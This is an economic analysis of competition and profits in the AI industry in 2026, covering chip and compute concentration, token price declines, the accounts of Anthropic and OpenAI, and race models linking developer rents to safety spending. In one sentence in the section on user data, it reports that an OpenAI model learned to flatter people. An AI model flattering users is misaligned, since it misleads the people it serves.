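Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, which means its customers paid about four times what the products cost to make. After research and other expenses, it kept $77.5 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue.

A rival with a good chip design would still face customers who have built their software around Nvidia's chips, and would have to find memory and packaging when Nvidia has already reserved much of the supply. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to slip to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, possibly because of more expensive memory or the switch to a new generation of chips.

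Some of Nvidia's most serious competition comes from its own customers. Google designs chips called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium chips. These are not graphics processors, so estimates that give Nvidia 90% or more of the graphics processor market exclude them. The chips matter most to developers that can use them instead of Nvidia's.

### Cloud companies and the compute developers use

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) shows that Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The main barrier to entry is the cost of building data centres on this scale.

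Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably had under half. The table gives rough estimates in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, out of a worldwide total of about 16 million.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
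|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Google, Amazon |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | xAI |
| Google DeepMind | Just under half of Google's 4 million in operation | Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Probably less than OpenAI | Meta |

Cloud companies have some power over developers that rent compute, but developers can split their business among several providers. OpenAI once depended on Microsoft alone and has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the first large data centre of xAI, a competitor. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also planned to buy many TPUs in 2026. Owning them would let it avoid part of the cloud companies' markup.

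The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Whether developers or cloud companies gain from such a rise depends on their contracts. If the market price rises from $2 to $2.60 an hour, a developer with several years left on a contract for a million chips at $2 saves about $5 billion a year. If the contract is about to expire, the developer will have to pay that much more to its cloud company to renew at the market price.

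Developers may have less bargaining power in a few years. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. They could then no longer grow by taking chips from other users, so their growth would depend on new production, and therefore on the factories and memory makers that are hardest to replace.

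### The case for a few dominant developers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why the model layer might end up with one or two sellers. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while answering one more question costs little. The same model can also plan a holiday, check a program for errors and edit a report. A developer with more customers can therefore spread its training costs across more of them and charge less than a smaller rival.

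They compare this with online platforms in the early 2000s. Many companies entered and lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others. The losses eventually drove most of them out, and the survivors earned monopoly rents. Economists say such a market has tipped. Platforms tipped partly because of network effects. These are weaker for AI, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a friend joins. But the cost of staying competitive rises much faster in AI than it did for platforms.

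Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year from serving customers, before training costs, and a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to train. The market can then support six developers. If those earnings double every year while training costs triple, it can support four developers after one year and two after two years. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster, so they do not predict this outcome.

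By November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra wrote, the market had become more competitive. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model in September 2023, but a little over a year later 16 developers had passed it. xAI got into the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of serving customers, a situation Korinek and Vipra describe as close to Bertrand competition. In that model, sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price equals marginal cost, and two sellers are enough if each can serve the whole market. Developers in this position could not recover their training costs, so they would have to pay for safety research with investors' money.

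Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where one company operates at several layers. Google designs chips, rents out compute, trains models and builds them into Gmail. A company like this can deny rivals chips or customers. It can also fairly charge less than they do, because it does not pay a separate markup at each layer. Nvidia has begun to move down the chain too, agreeing to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models.

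### Fast followers and easy switching

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that fixed costs protect a developer only if they stay high for the competitors that follow it. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost a competitor about $350 million a year from now. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model in late 2024 for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made this possible.

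They also think user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems more than records of what customers typed. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as when OpenAI found that one of its models had started to flatter people.

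Their argument that fixed costs are modest is less convincing. They compare a training cost of about $1 billion with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of over $13 billion, but the cost of a single training run excludes the experiments before it, researchers' pay and work on the next model. They attribute developers' losses largely to this kind of investment. If a developer has to keep making it to stay at the frontier, it should count as a fixed cost.

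Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which four developers each earn $10 trillion a year in revenue by 2045, in a world economy of $672 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as a grocery chain's, so each makes $100 billion in profit. A tenth of that would give a developer $10 billion a year for safety. But if only one developer spent an extra 1% of its revenue on safety, and it could not raise its prices, it would make no profit.

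Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect most of the value of AI to go to others rather than to its developers. Their first thesis is that competition between models will stay intense, because a company can switch from one model to another by changing a setting in its software. If the leading developers all raised their prices, customers could turn to open-weight models. They compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $25 per million output tokens, with MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, at $1.15.

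A cheap open-weight model may do little to limit the price of a better one. A task that takes 100,000 tokens of output costs $2.50 with the expensive model and about $0.12 with the cheap one. If the better model saves five minutes of checking by an employee who costs $60 an hour, it is worth $5 more, so the customer would keep using it even if its price doubled. An open-weight model limits what a developer can charge for work that both models do equally well, but for harder work the main limit is the price of another frontier model.

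Their second thesis is that the companies that make chips and memory will keep their power. They cite projections that AI will take 60% of the capacity of TSMC's N3 production process in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. Advanced logic chips would then no longer be easy to get. They also observe that TSMC and Nvidia ration their output instead of raising prices until demand matches supply, and suggest that both want the market to grow. This weakens the claim that all the rent stays upstream, because a supplier that charges less than buyers would pay leaves some of the rent to whoever gets an allocation, which can include developers.

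Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, were more optimistic about developers' prospects. They argued in May that AI agents had made tokens much more valuable to customers while better chips and software had made them cheaper to produce. A shortage of compute could let developers keep part of the gap between that value and the cost of production, because a rival with no spare chips cannot take their customers by cutting its price. Developers would lose this protection once compute became plentiful.

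Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in their third thesis that a lack of intelligence rarely holds organisations back. A tax authority could use AI to flag suspicious returns, but officials would still have to justify each decision in law and handle the appeals. A slightly better model would help little with those tasks. The gains would go to the organisations that manage to rebuild their work around AI.

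### Lock-in through applications

Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, agree that developers can't earn much from selling tokens alone. They calculate that developers with a 5% net margin would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue to recover the expected investment in AI infrastructure within five years. But they think developers can earn more by selling applications that customers find hard to leave. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades this way.

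A company that only sends questions to a model can easily switch to another, but an AI agent that has worked with every team for a year, remembers past decisions and runs several of the company's processes is harder to replace. Employees may also have learned to work with one product and forgotten how to do the job without it. Some customers become attached to a model's manner, and protests led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Buyers also tend to stay with a supplier they trust when the quality of work is hard to judge, as with legal advice.

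An application could eventually let a developer charge for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint it resolves. The price would then depend on what the work is worth to the customer, and cheaper compute would raise the developer's margin. For now, results are hard to measure and easy to manipulate. For example, a customer paying per complaint could combine several complaints into one message.

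Developers seem unlikely to lock in many customers. Other software companies often hold the records an agent needs and can restrict access to them. Large buyers can insist on a contractual right to move their data. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already pay for, which makes a separate product from OpenAI or Anthropic look like an extra expense. Customers could be locked in to Microsoft while developers still compete to supply it with models.

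Another possibility, according to the OECD, is that buyers will worry more about security as agents gain access to more of their systems. They may then prefer a supplier that sells the model, cloud service and security together, which would favour the largest technology companies.

### A lead that grows by itself

A developer can also use its best model to build the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. If a developer is six months ahead of its closest rival and its AI lets it do research 20% faster than that rival, it will be more than eight months ahead a year later. The lead could keep growing as long as further progress does not become too difficult and the rival cannot copy the leader's methods. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner ends up with a monopoly.

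Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that self-improvement might defeat their first thesis in some uses, possibly including coding. Narayanan and Kapur consider a leap large enough to end competition highly implausible. Both views are compatible with a smaller effect, in which self-improvement delays followers from catching up and so gives the leader longer to earn back its training costs.

The leader also has to decide whether to sell its best model, because selling it lets rivals use it for their own research, which reduces the leader's advantage. Keeping the model private gives up revenue now in the hope of a larger lead later. Self-improving AI could therefore reduce a developer's income for a time while strengthening its position.

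### Where the rents would go

The OECD's view of the market lies between these accounts. It counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, and finds that a model usually offers the best quality for its price for only a few months. It sees the greatest structural risks in chips and cloud services, and in companies that control several layers of the supply chain. It also lists self-improving AI among the reasons a lead in models could become permanent.

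| Account | Who collects most of the rent | What reaches frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Vipra, if the market tips | One or two developers, or integrated companies | A great deal, for the survivors |
| Goldstein and Salib | Customers, and possibly chip or cloud companies | Short-lived rents for the leader, then thin margins |
| Garicano and Saa-Requejo | Chip and memory makers, and organisations that use AI well | Little |
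| *Up the Stack* | Owners of applications that customers cannot easily leave | A great deal, unless Microsoft and other software companies win |
| Self-improving AI | The leading developer | A great deal for the leader, perhaps after a delay |

For now, the evidence best supports Garicano and Saa-Requejo's second thesis, because Nvidia's and SK Hynix's accounts already show their rents. But much of that rent comes from scarcity. If compute became as plentiful as the argument about safety funding assumes, chip and memory makers would lose much of it, and developers would pay less for chip time. Only developers with a lasting lead, or with applications customers can't easily leave, could keep much of that saving.

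Of the companies that do safety work, Google is in the most secure position. It can charge above cost as a chip designer, a cloud company, a developer or a seller of applications, though nothing obliges it to spend its cloud profits on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on being able to charge above cost for models and applications.

Suppliers that charge above cost can still invest the extra profit back in AI developers, which can help pay for safety research. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank were among the investors in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026, according to a report that Goldstein and Salib cite.

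## What prices and company accounts show in 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, even though token prices fell by about half during the year. It is hard to tell whether the lower prices slowed that growth, or what would have happened without new models and new uses.

### How far token prices fell

No single price covers all AI use, but the public indexes fell by similar amounts. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Silicon Data's index, which averages spending per million tokens across many models, fell 54%, from $2.07 in late May to under $1 in October. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, tracks what its business customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Its index fell 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February.

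Some of this came from straightforward price cuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes from June to September. The table shows the main ones, in dollars per million tokens of new input, output and cached input.

| Date | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
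| September 1 | Fable 5.1, replacing Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol, replacing GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |

Cached input is text the model has already processed. An AI agent writing a program may take hundreds of steps, and at each one the model needs everything that came before. The developer stores the processed text and charges much less to reuse it. According to Woolf, cached input makes up 96% to 99% of the total when agents write code.

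More use of agents therefore lowers the average price of a token even if every listed price stays the same. If a customer of Opus 5 asks short questions, and 80% of the tokens are new input and 20% are output, the average price is $9 per million tokens. If the customer switches to agents, and 96% of the tokens are cached, 3% are new input and 1% are output, the average drops to $0.88, though the customer may well be spending more in total. If the customer then moves to Opus 5.5 with the same mix of tokens, a true price cut lowers the average by another 42%, to $0.51.

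Customers also moved to cheaper models. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. Some businesses had told Ramp that they now set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. This shift explains only part of the fall in price. Even if the cheaper models had been free, moving from 53% to 45% would have lowered the average price by only 15%. The share was also higher in September than at the start of July, so it cannot explain a decline over the whole summer. Moves between models within each group, such as from Fable to Opus, could also have contributed to the fall.

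Open-weight models affect Silicon Data's index more than Ramp's, which excludes them. Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used services that give access to such models. Open-weight models may still have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices, since they limit what a developer can charge for easier work.

The listed prices show large cuts, but none of these sources breaks down how much of the overall fall came from price cuts, cheaper models or caching. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that by September 9 the average price businesses paid had fallen to 48 cents per million tokens at OpenAI and 90 cents at Anthropic. Half of the cuts in the table came after that date.

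The price per token also differs from the cost of completing a task. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 completes a task for about 40% less than Opus 5, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's registration document. Better models can lower the cost further by needing fewer attempts, while agents that use more tokens on each task raise it.

### Flat spending on rising use

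Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September but spent about the same amount on them. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that this was the first time use had risen without a rise in spending. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that spending grew 42% in July and 1.5% across the next two months.

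Flat spending at a falling price is what a price elasticity of demand of one would produce. More generally,

apparent elasticity = 1 + ln(new spending / old spending) / ln(old price / new price).

If the average price fell by 30% over the two months, about midway between the falls Roytburg reports for OpenAI and Anthropic, and spending was flat, then use must have risen by 43%, which gives an apparent elasticity of 1. If spending instead rose by 1.5%, the apparent elasticity is 1.04.

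October was similar. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending rose 1.65% to a new peak, with growth of 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. The average price fell 21% over roughly the same month, which implies that use rose 29%, for an apparent elasticity of 1.07.

These calculations assume that use would not have changed if prices had stayed the same, which is unlikely for a technology spreading this fast. The table shows how the answer changes if spending is flat and the price falls by 30%.

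| Change in use if prices had not fallen | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| −10% | 1.3 |
| None | 1.0 |
| +20% | 0.5 |

Some evidence supports each row. Ramp points out that many engineers take holidays in August, which would temporarily lower use. But Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that average monthly token spending by businesses rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Two more months at that pace would have raised spending by over 50% without any price cut. If demand was still growing even half as fast, the true elasticity was well below one.

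Fixed budgets can also produce an apparent elasticity of one. A company that has set aside $100,000 a month for AI will spend that much whatever tokens cost, at least until its managers revise the budget. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president questioned whether the money had been well spent. After an experience like that, a company might keep to a fixed sum for a while. Caching can also make elasticity appear to be one. If agents reread more stored text, the number of tokens rises and their average price falls, even though the customer gets no more work done and pays about the same.

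The data are also noisy. About 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the whole group, so a few large customers can move the total. Ramp also revises its figures as late transactions arrive. It raised its July estimate for the heaviest spenders from about $7,400 to $8,000 per employee per month, then reported a fall to $7,205 in August. By October, its estimate was $10,200.

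Data from Vercel, a company whose software connects programmers to many models, look more favourable to AI developers. Woolf reports that the cost of a token there had dropped to 43% of its April level while total spending rose. But Vercel may have gained customers, which would raise total spending without showing how anyone responded to prices.

A developer could not predict how a price cut would affect its own revenue from an estimate for the whole market, even a reliable one. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars can move from one provider to another when a new model comes out. A developer that cuts its price can therefore take sales from rivals as well as attract new use, then lose those gains when rivals respond. If all developers cut prices and total spending stays flat, their combined revenue stays the same but they have to serve many more tokens.

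### Anthropic's revenue and compute costs

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares, and an amendment in November added the third quarter. Customers who pay by use provided 83% of its revenue in 2025, so changes in token prices affect revenue quickly. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) with compute costs from Sacra, a research firm. The first-quarter results and the compute costs for the first two quarters are calculated from the published totals and ratios.

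| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 160% of its $4.6 billion revenue. Huxiu puts the share at 48% for the first half of 2026, but the dollar amounts in the same article work out to 55%. The 48% figure matches the second quarter alone. These costs include training and research as well as serving customers, so the profit on each token sold can't be calculated from them.

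Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute as in the same months of 2025, while its revenue rose about 13-fold. Compute costs stopped falling as a share of revenue in the third quarter, when they rose by $4.3 billion and revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so about 80% of the extra revenue went on extra compute.

Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, which used no cash in the quarter. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If long-term contracts could have supplied the short-notice compute for a third less, it would have made a profit of about $1.1 billion even with the donation charges.

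A company that pays extra for compute at short notice is facing a shortage. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, even as the tokens produced on those chips got cheaper. Token prices could fall because models became more efficient and developers competed. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less compute than Opus 5 and that its price reflected this. The evidence from 2026 therefore shows how cheaper tokens affect a developer while chips are scarce, but the argument about safety funding concerns a world where chips are abundant.

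Price cuts on new models and discounts to customers reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is only about 3% of third-quarter revenue, much less than the fall in Ramp's index would suggest. One reason is that Opus 5.5 went on sale only nine days before the quarter ended. The $600 million also seems to leave out revenue lost when customers switched to cheaper models or used more cached tokens. The fourth quarter will be the first full quarter at September's prices.

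Revenue growth of 47% in the third quarter is consistent with flat spending in August and September, because quarterly revenue can rise sharply even if monthly revenue has stopped growing. If Anthropic had earned $3.0 billion in April, $3.85 billion in May, $4.7 billion in June and $5.65 billion in each of the next three months, its quarterly revenue would have risen by 47%. The actual monthly figures may be quite different, but the published totals do not rule out a stall late in the summer.

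### Losses that use no cash

Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, which looks alarming beside its operating results. A reader of ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) could easily conclude that the company was spending far more than it earned.

Most of Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion on notes that convert into a fixed number of shares, and its share price then quadruples, the notes are worth about $4 billion to the lender. The company records a loss of about $3 billion, although it has not paid anyone that money. Changes in the value of notes and similar agreements accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's net loss, while its operations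 lost $0.7 billion.

A loss of this kind grows when investors value the company more highly, which makes it easier to raise money, so the loss is almost useless as a guide to what the company can afford. Cash is a better guide. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra, and $3.9 billion over the first six, according to Mowshowitz. That implies about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, despite the operating loss. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

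### Commitments to buy compute

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Rijo describes the payments as covering the next two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, they would cost about $45 billion a year, compared with the $39 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter. Over ten years, they would cost $90 billion a year, and Anthropic would need to keep growing to afford them.

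The total rose quickly as the company signed new deals and published more details. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) covered the original filing a week before the amendment. The commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion in the original filing to $121.3 billion in the amendment.

Long contracts protect a developer when compute is scarce, but they could hurt it badly if compute became plentiful. In an earlier example, halving a 6-cent cost of chip time raised a developer's margin on a 10-cent piece of work from 4 cents to 7. The developer gets that gain only if it can buy at the new price. If it has agreed to pay 6 cents for many years, a new rival paying 3 cents can charge 5, and the older company loses a cent on every piece of work if it matches that price. Anthropic's risk depends on how far its contracts fix prices and whether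 it can cancel or resell compute it doesn't need. But a developer with commitments this large can't count on cheaper compute to improve its profits.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's finances are less well documented. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. The net loss was $60.4 billion, so most of the loss again came from outside the company's operations.

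The more recent evidence is worse. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter, about two-thirds of its loss for the whole of 2025, and describes its revenue as flattening out. In Ramp's data for October, business spending on OpenAI's tokens grew 2.1% in a month, slightly faster than spending on Anthropic's but far below the growth both companies had earlier in the year.

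Anthropic was close to breaking even on its operations while OpenAI was losing billions of dollars, though both sold tokens in the same market and rented scarce chips. The difference must come from their prices, customers, contracts and spending on new models, because compute's share of the economy's income was the same for both companies.

### Two measures of the elasticity of substitution

Economists would like to use figures like these to estimate how easily AI replaces human work across the economy. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, propose watching two things. One is the share of income that goes to AI capital, by which they mean the software, data and compute behind AI. The other is its rental price, the cost of using a unit of that capital for a given time. With the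 same kind of production function as in the earlier two-input example, the two are related by

ln(AI's share / labour's share) = constant + (σ − 1) ln(wage / rental price).

A falling rental price raises AI's share only if σ is above one. Few businesses own the AI they use, so nobody observes most rental prices directly. Bontadini and colleagues argue that, under competition, the price of AI services falls at the same rate as the rental price. Token prices, adjusted for quality improvements, could therefore stand in for the rental price.

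Taken at face value, the Ramp data for August and September imply a σ of about one, because spending stayed flat while prices fell. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year earlier. If that growth were typical of AI as a whole and token prices had halved relative to wages over the same year, the formula would give a σ of 4.6.

The two answers differ so much because the "constant" depends on what AI can do and how many uses businesses have found for it, and both changed a great deal within the year. The yearly figures would fit a σ of 0.5 just as well if demand for AI at any given price had grown about 17-fold. Growth that large is not absurd, since better models were arriving every few months and Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

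Official statistics also understate AI's income in the firms that use it. An accounting firm might pay $1 million in wages, earn $20,000 from AI software it owns and spend $80,000 on tokens. National accounts treat the tokens as a purchase from another business, like paper or electricity, so AI's income in the firm appears to be 2% of wages. Counting the tokens as rent for AI capital would make it 10%. The accounts instead record the $80,000 as income of the cloud company or developer. According to Bontadini and colleagues, this makes AI look less widespread than it is and biases estimates of σ downward for the firms that use it. In figures for the whole economy, the understatement at users and the overstatement at sellers roughly cancel, unless the sellers earn economic rents.

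Developers' accounts record token sales directly, which avoids this problem. But the accounts also include rents, and they cover the least typical companies. A few developers do most of the investment in advanced models, and Bontadini and colleagues warn that estimates from aggregate data may mainly reflect how easily those companies replace their own workers with AI.

Token prices also don't account for changes in quality. If a token costs half as much and does twice as much useful work, the price of the work has fallen by 75%. Using only the 50% fall in the token price overstates how strongly AI's share responds to price, which pushes the estimate of σ too far from one in either direction.

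AI's small share of income makes these problems worse. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI applications, models, tools and cloud services brought in about $72 billion worldwide in 2025, less than 0.1% of the world economy. At that size, more compute alone would raise total income from compute only if σ were almost one or higher. But one large new use can easily outweigh the effect of a price cut. From June to October, customer support rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, while engineering teams still made up 72%. Cheaper tokens probably helped some companies automate customer support, but so did models that had become good enough for it.

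Lower prices may also take years to have their full effect, because companies first have to invest in reorganising work around AI. Bontadini and colleagues think companies have invested too little in this so far, and their preliminary estimates fit that view.

Business use of AI still follows the working week. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sundays accounted for 9.8% of weekly token use in the last quarter of 2025 but only 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. If each engineer can supervise only so many agents, halving the price of tokens won't double the number of tokens each engineer uses, which would help explain why spending stalled when prices fell. That limit would matter much less once companies trusted agents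 to work through the weekend on their own, and spending could then respond far more strongly to prices than it did in 2026.

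## How profits and competition affect racing between developers

A developer that expects to earn less from AI has less reason to hurry, but it may also be less able to afford a delay. Both effects matter for safety because a delay gives researchers more time to find a model's faults before anyone builds a stronger one.

A developer's incentive to rush depends on how much more it gains from coming first than second. Suppose that spending an extra $5 billion would bring its next model out three months sooner and raise its chance of leading the market from 40% to 50%. If leading is worth $100 billion more than coming second, the expected gain from rushing is $10 billion, so the developer will spend the money. With a difference of $30 billion, the expected gain falls to $3 billion, which is too little to justify the expense, and the developer won't rush.

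How easily a developer can delay a release for testing depends on its profit margin and its lead over rivals. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales holds a model back for testing and loses a tenth of its sales to a rival. If long contracts fix its compute costs, its profit falls by $2 billion. With a 30% margin, it still makes $4 billion. With a 5% margin, it goes from a profit of $1 billion to a loss of $1 billion. The delay costs $2 billion in both cases, so the thin margin changes the decision only if the developer can't cover the loss from savings or investors. A developer with a six-month lead can also test for three months and still release first, which a one-month lead doesn't allow. Competition tends to reduce margins and shorten leads at the same time.

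### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by skimping on safety. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between zero and one. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

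Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

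s = μ/(en).

Let μ be the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, e the enmity between teams, and n the number of teams. Teams choose full safety if μ/(ne) is more than one. When μ and e both equal one, safety is 0.5 with two teams. It falls to 0.2 with five, because a team that seldom wins seldom suffers from having cut corners.

Information usually makes matters worse. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it lowers its safety far enough to keep the second team from overtaking it. Its safety level is then

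s = Δ/e,

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is one, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Each team knows its own capability | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

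Extra teams raise the risk in every pair of rows here. But they can lower it slightly if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that takes chances is less likely to win against more rivals. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, uses a different model, in which disaster strikes once the players' activity passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having a second competitor at all, and further competitors make everyone less reckless.

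Under the formula for public capabilities, lower rents could either raise or lower safety. Suppose a team values winning at 10, a rival's success at 2 and a disaster at 0, so e is 0.8. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.25. If the value of winning falls to 4 and nothing else changes, e falls to 0.5 and safety rises to 0.4. But if the competition that lowered the value of winning also halved the lead, safety would be only 0.2, lower than at the start. If the values of winning and losing both halve, to 5 and 1, e stays at 0.8 and safety doesn't change. Teams become more cautious only when the gap between winning and losing shrinks relative to what they would lose in a disaster.

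Safety in this model costs a team speed and nothing else, so the model cannot show what happens when money for safety runs short.

### Models with smaller prizes and budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

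They also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of reaching AGI, allowing for the risk, turns from positive to negative for the firms, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account of the research, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical size, they can also make AGI safer, presumably because each firm expects to gain from AGI and spends part of the money on surviving it. Above that size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. So if falling rents shrank every developer's budget, AGI would arrive later, and it would be more dangerous if there were few developers and less dangerous if there were many. The worry about safety funding therefore fits a concentrated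 industry best. If falling rents instead drove some developers out, the remaining ones would put less of the industry's resources into speed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the prize directly. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth 3B. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a developer's odds of winning by 2.5.

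| Case | Compute share for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers, prize of 3B | 50% | 75% |
| Three developers, prize of B | 8% | 49% |
| Two developers, prize of 3B | 11% | 53% |
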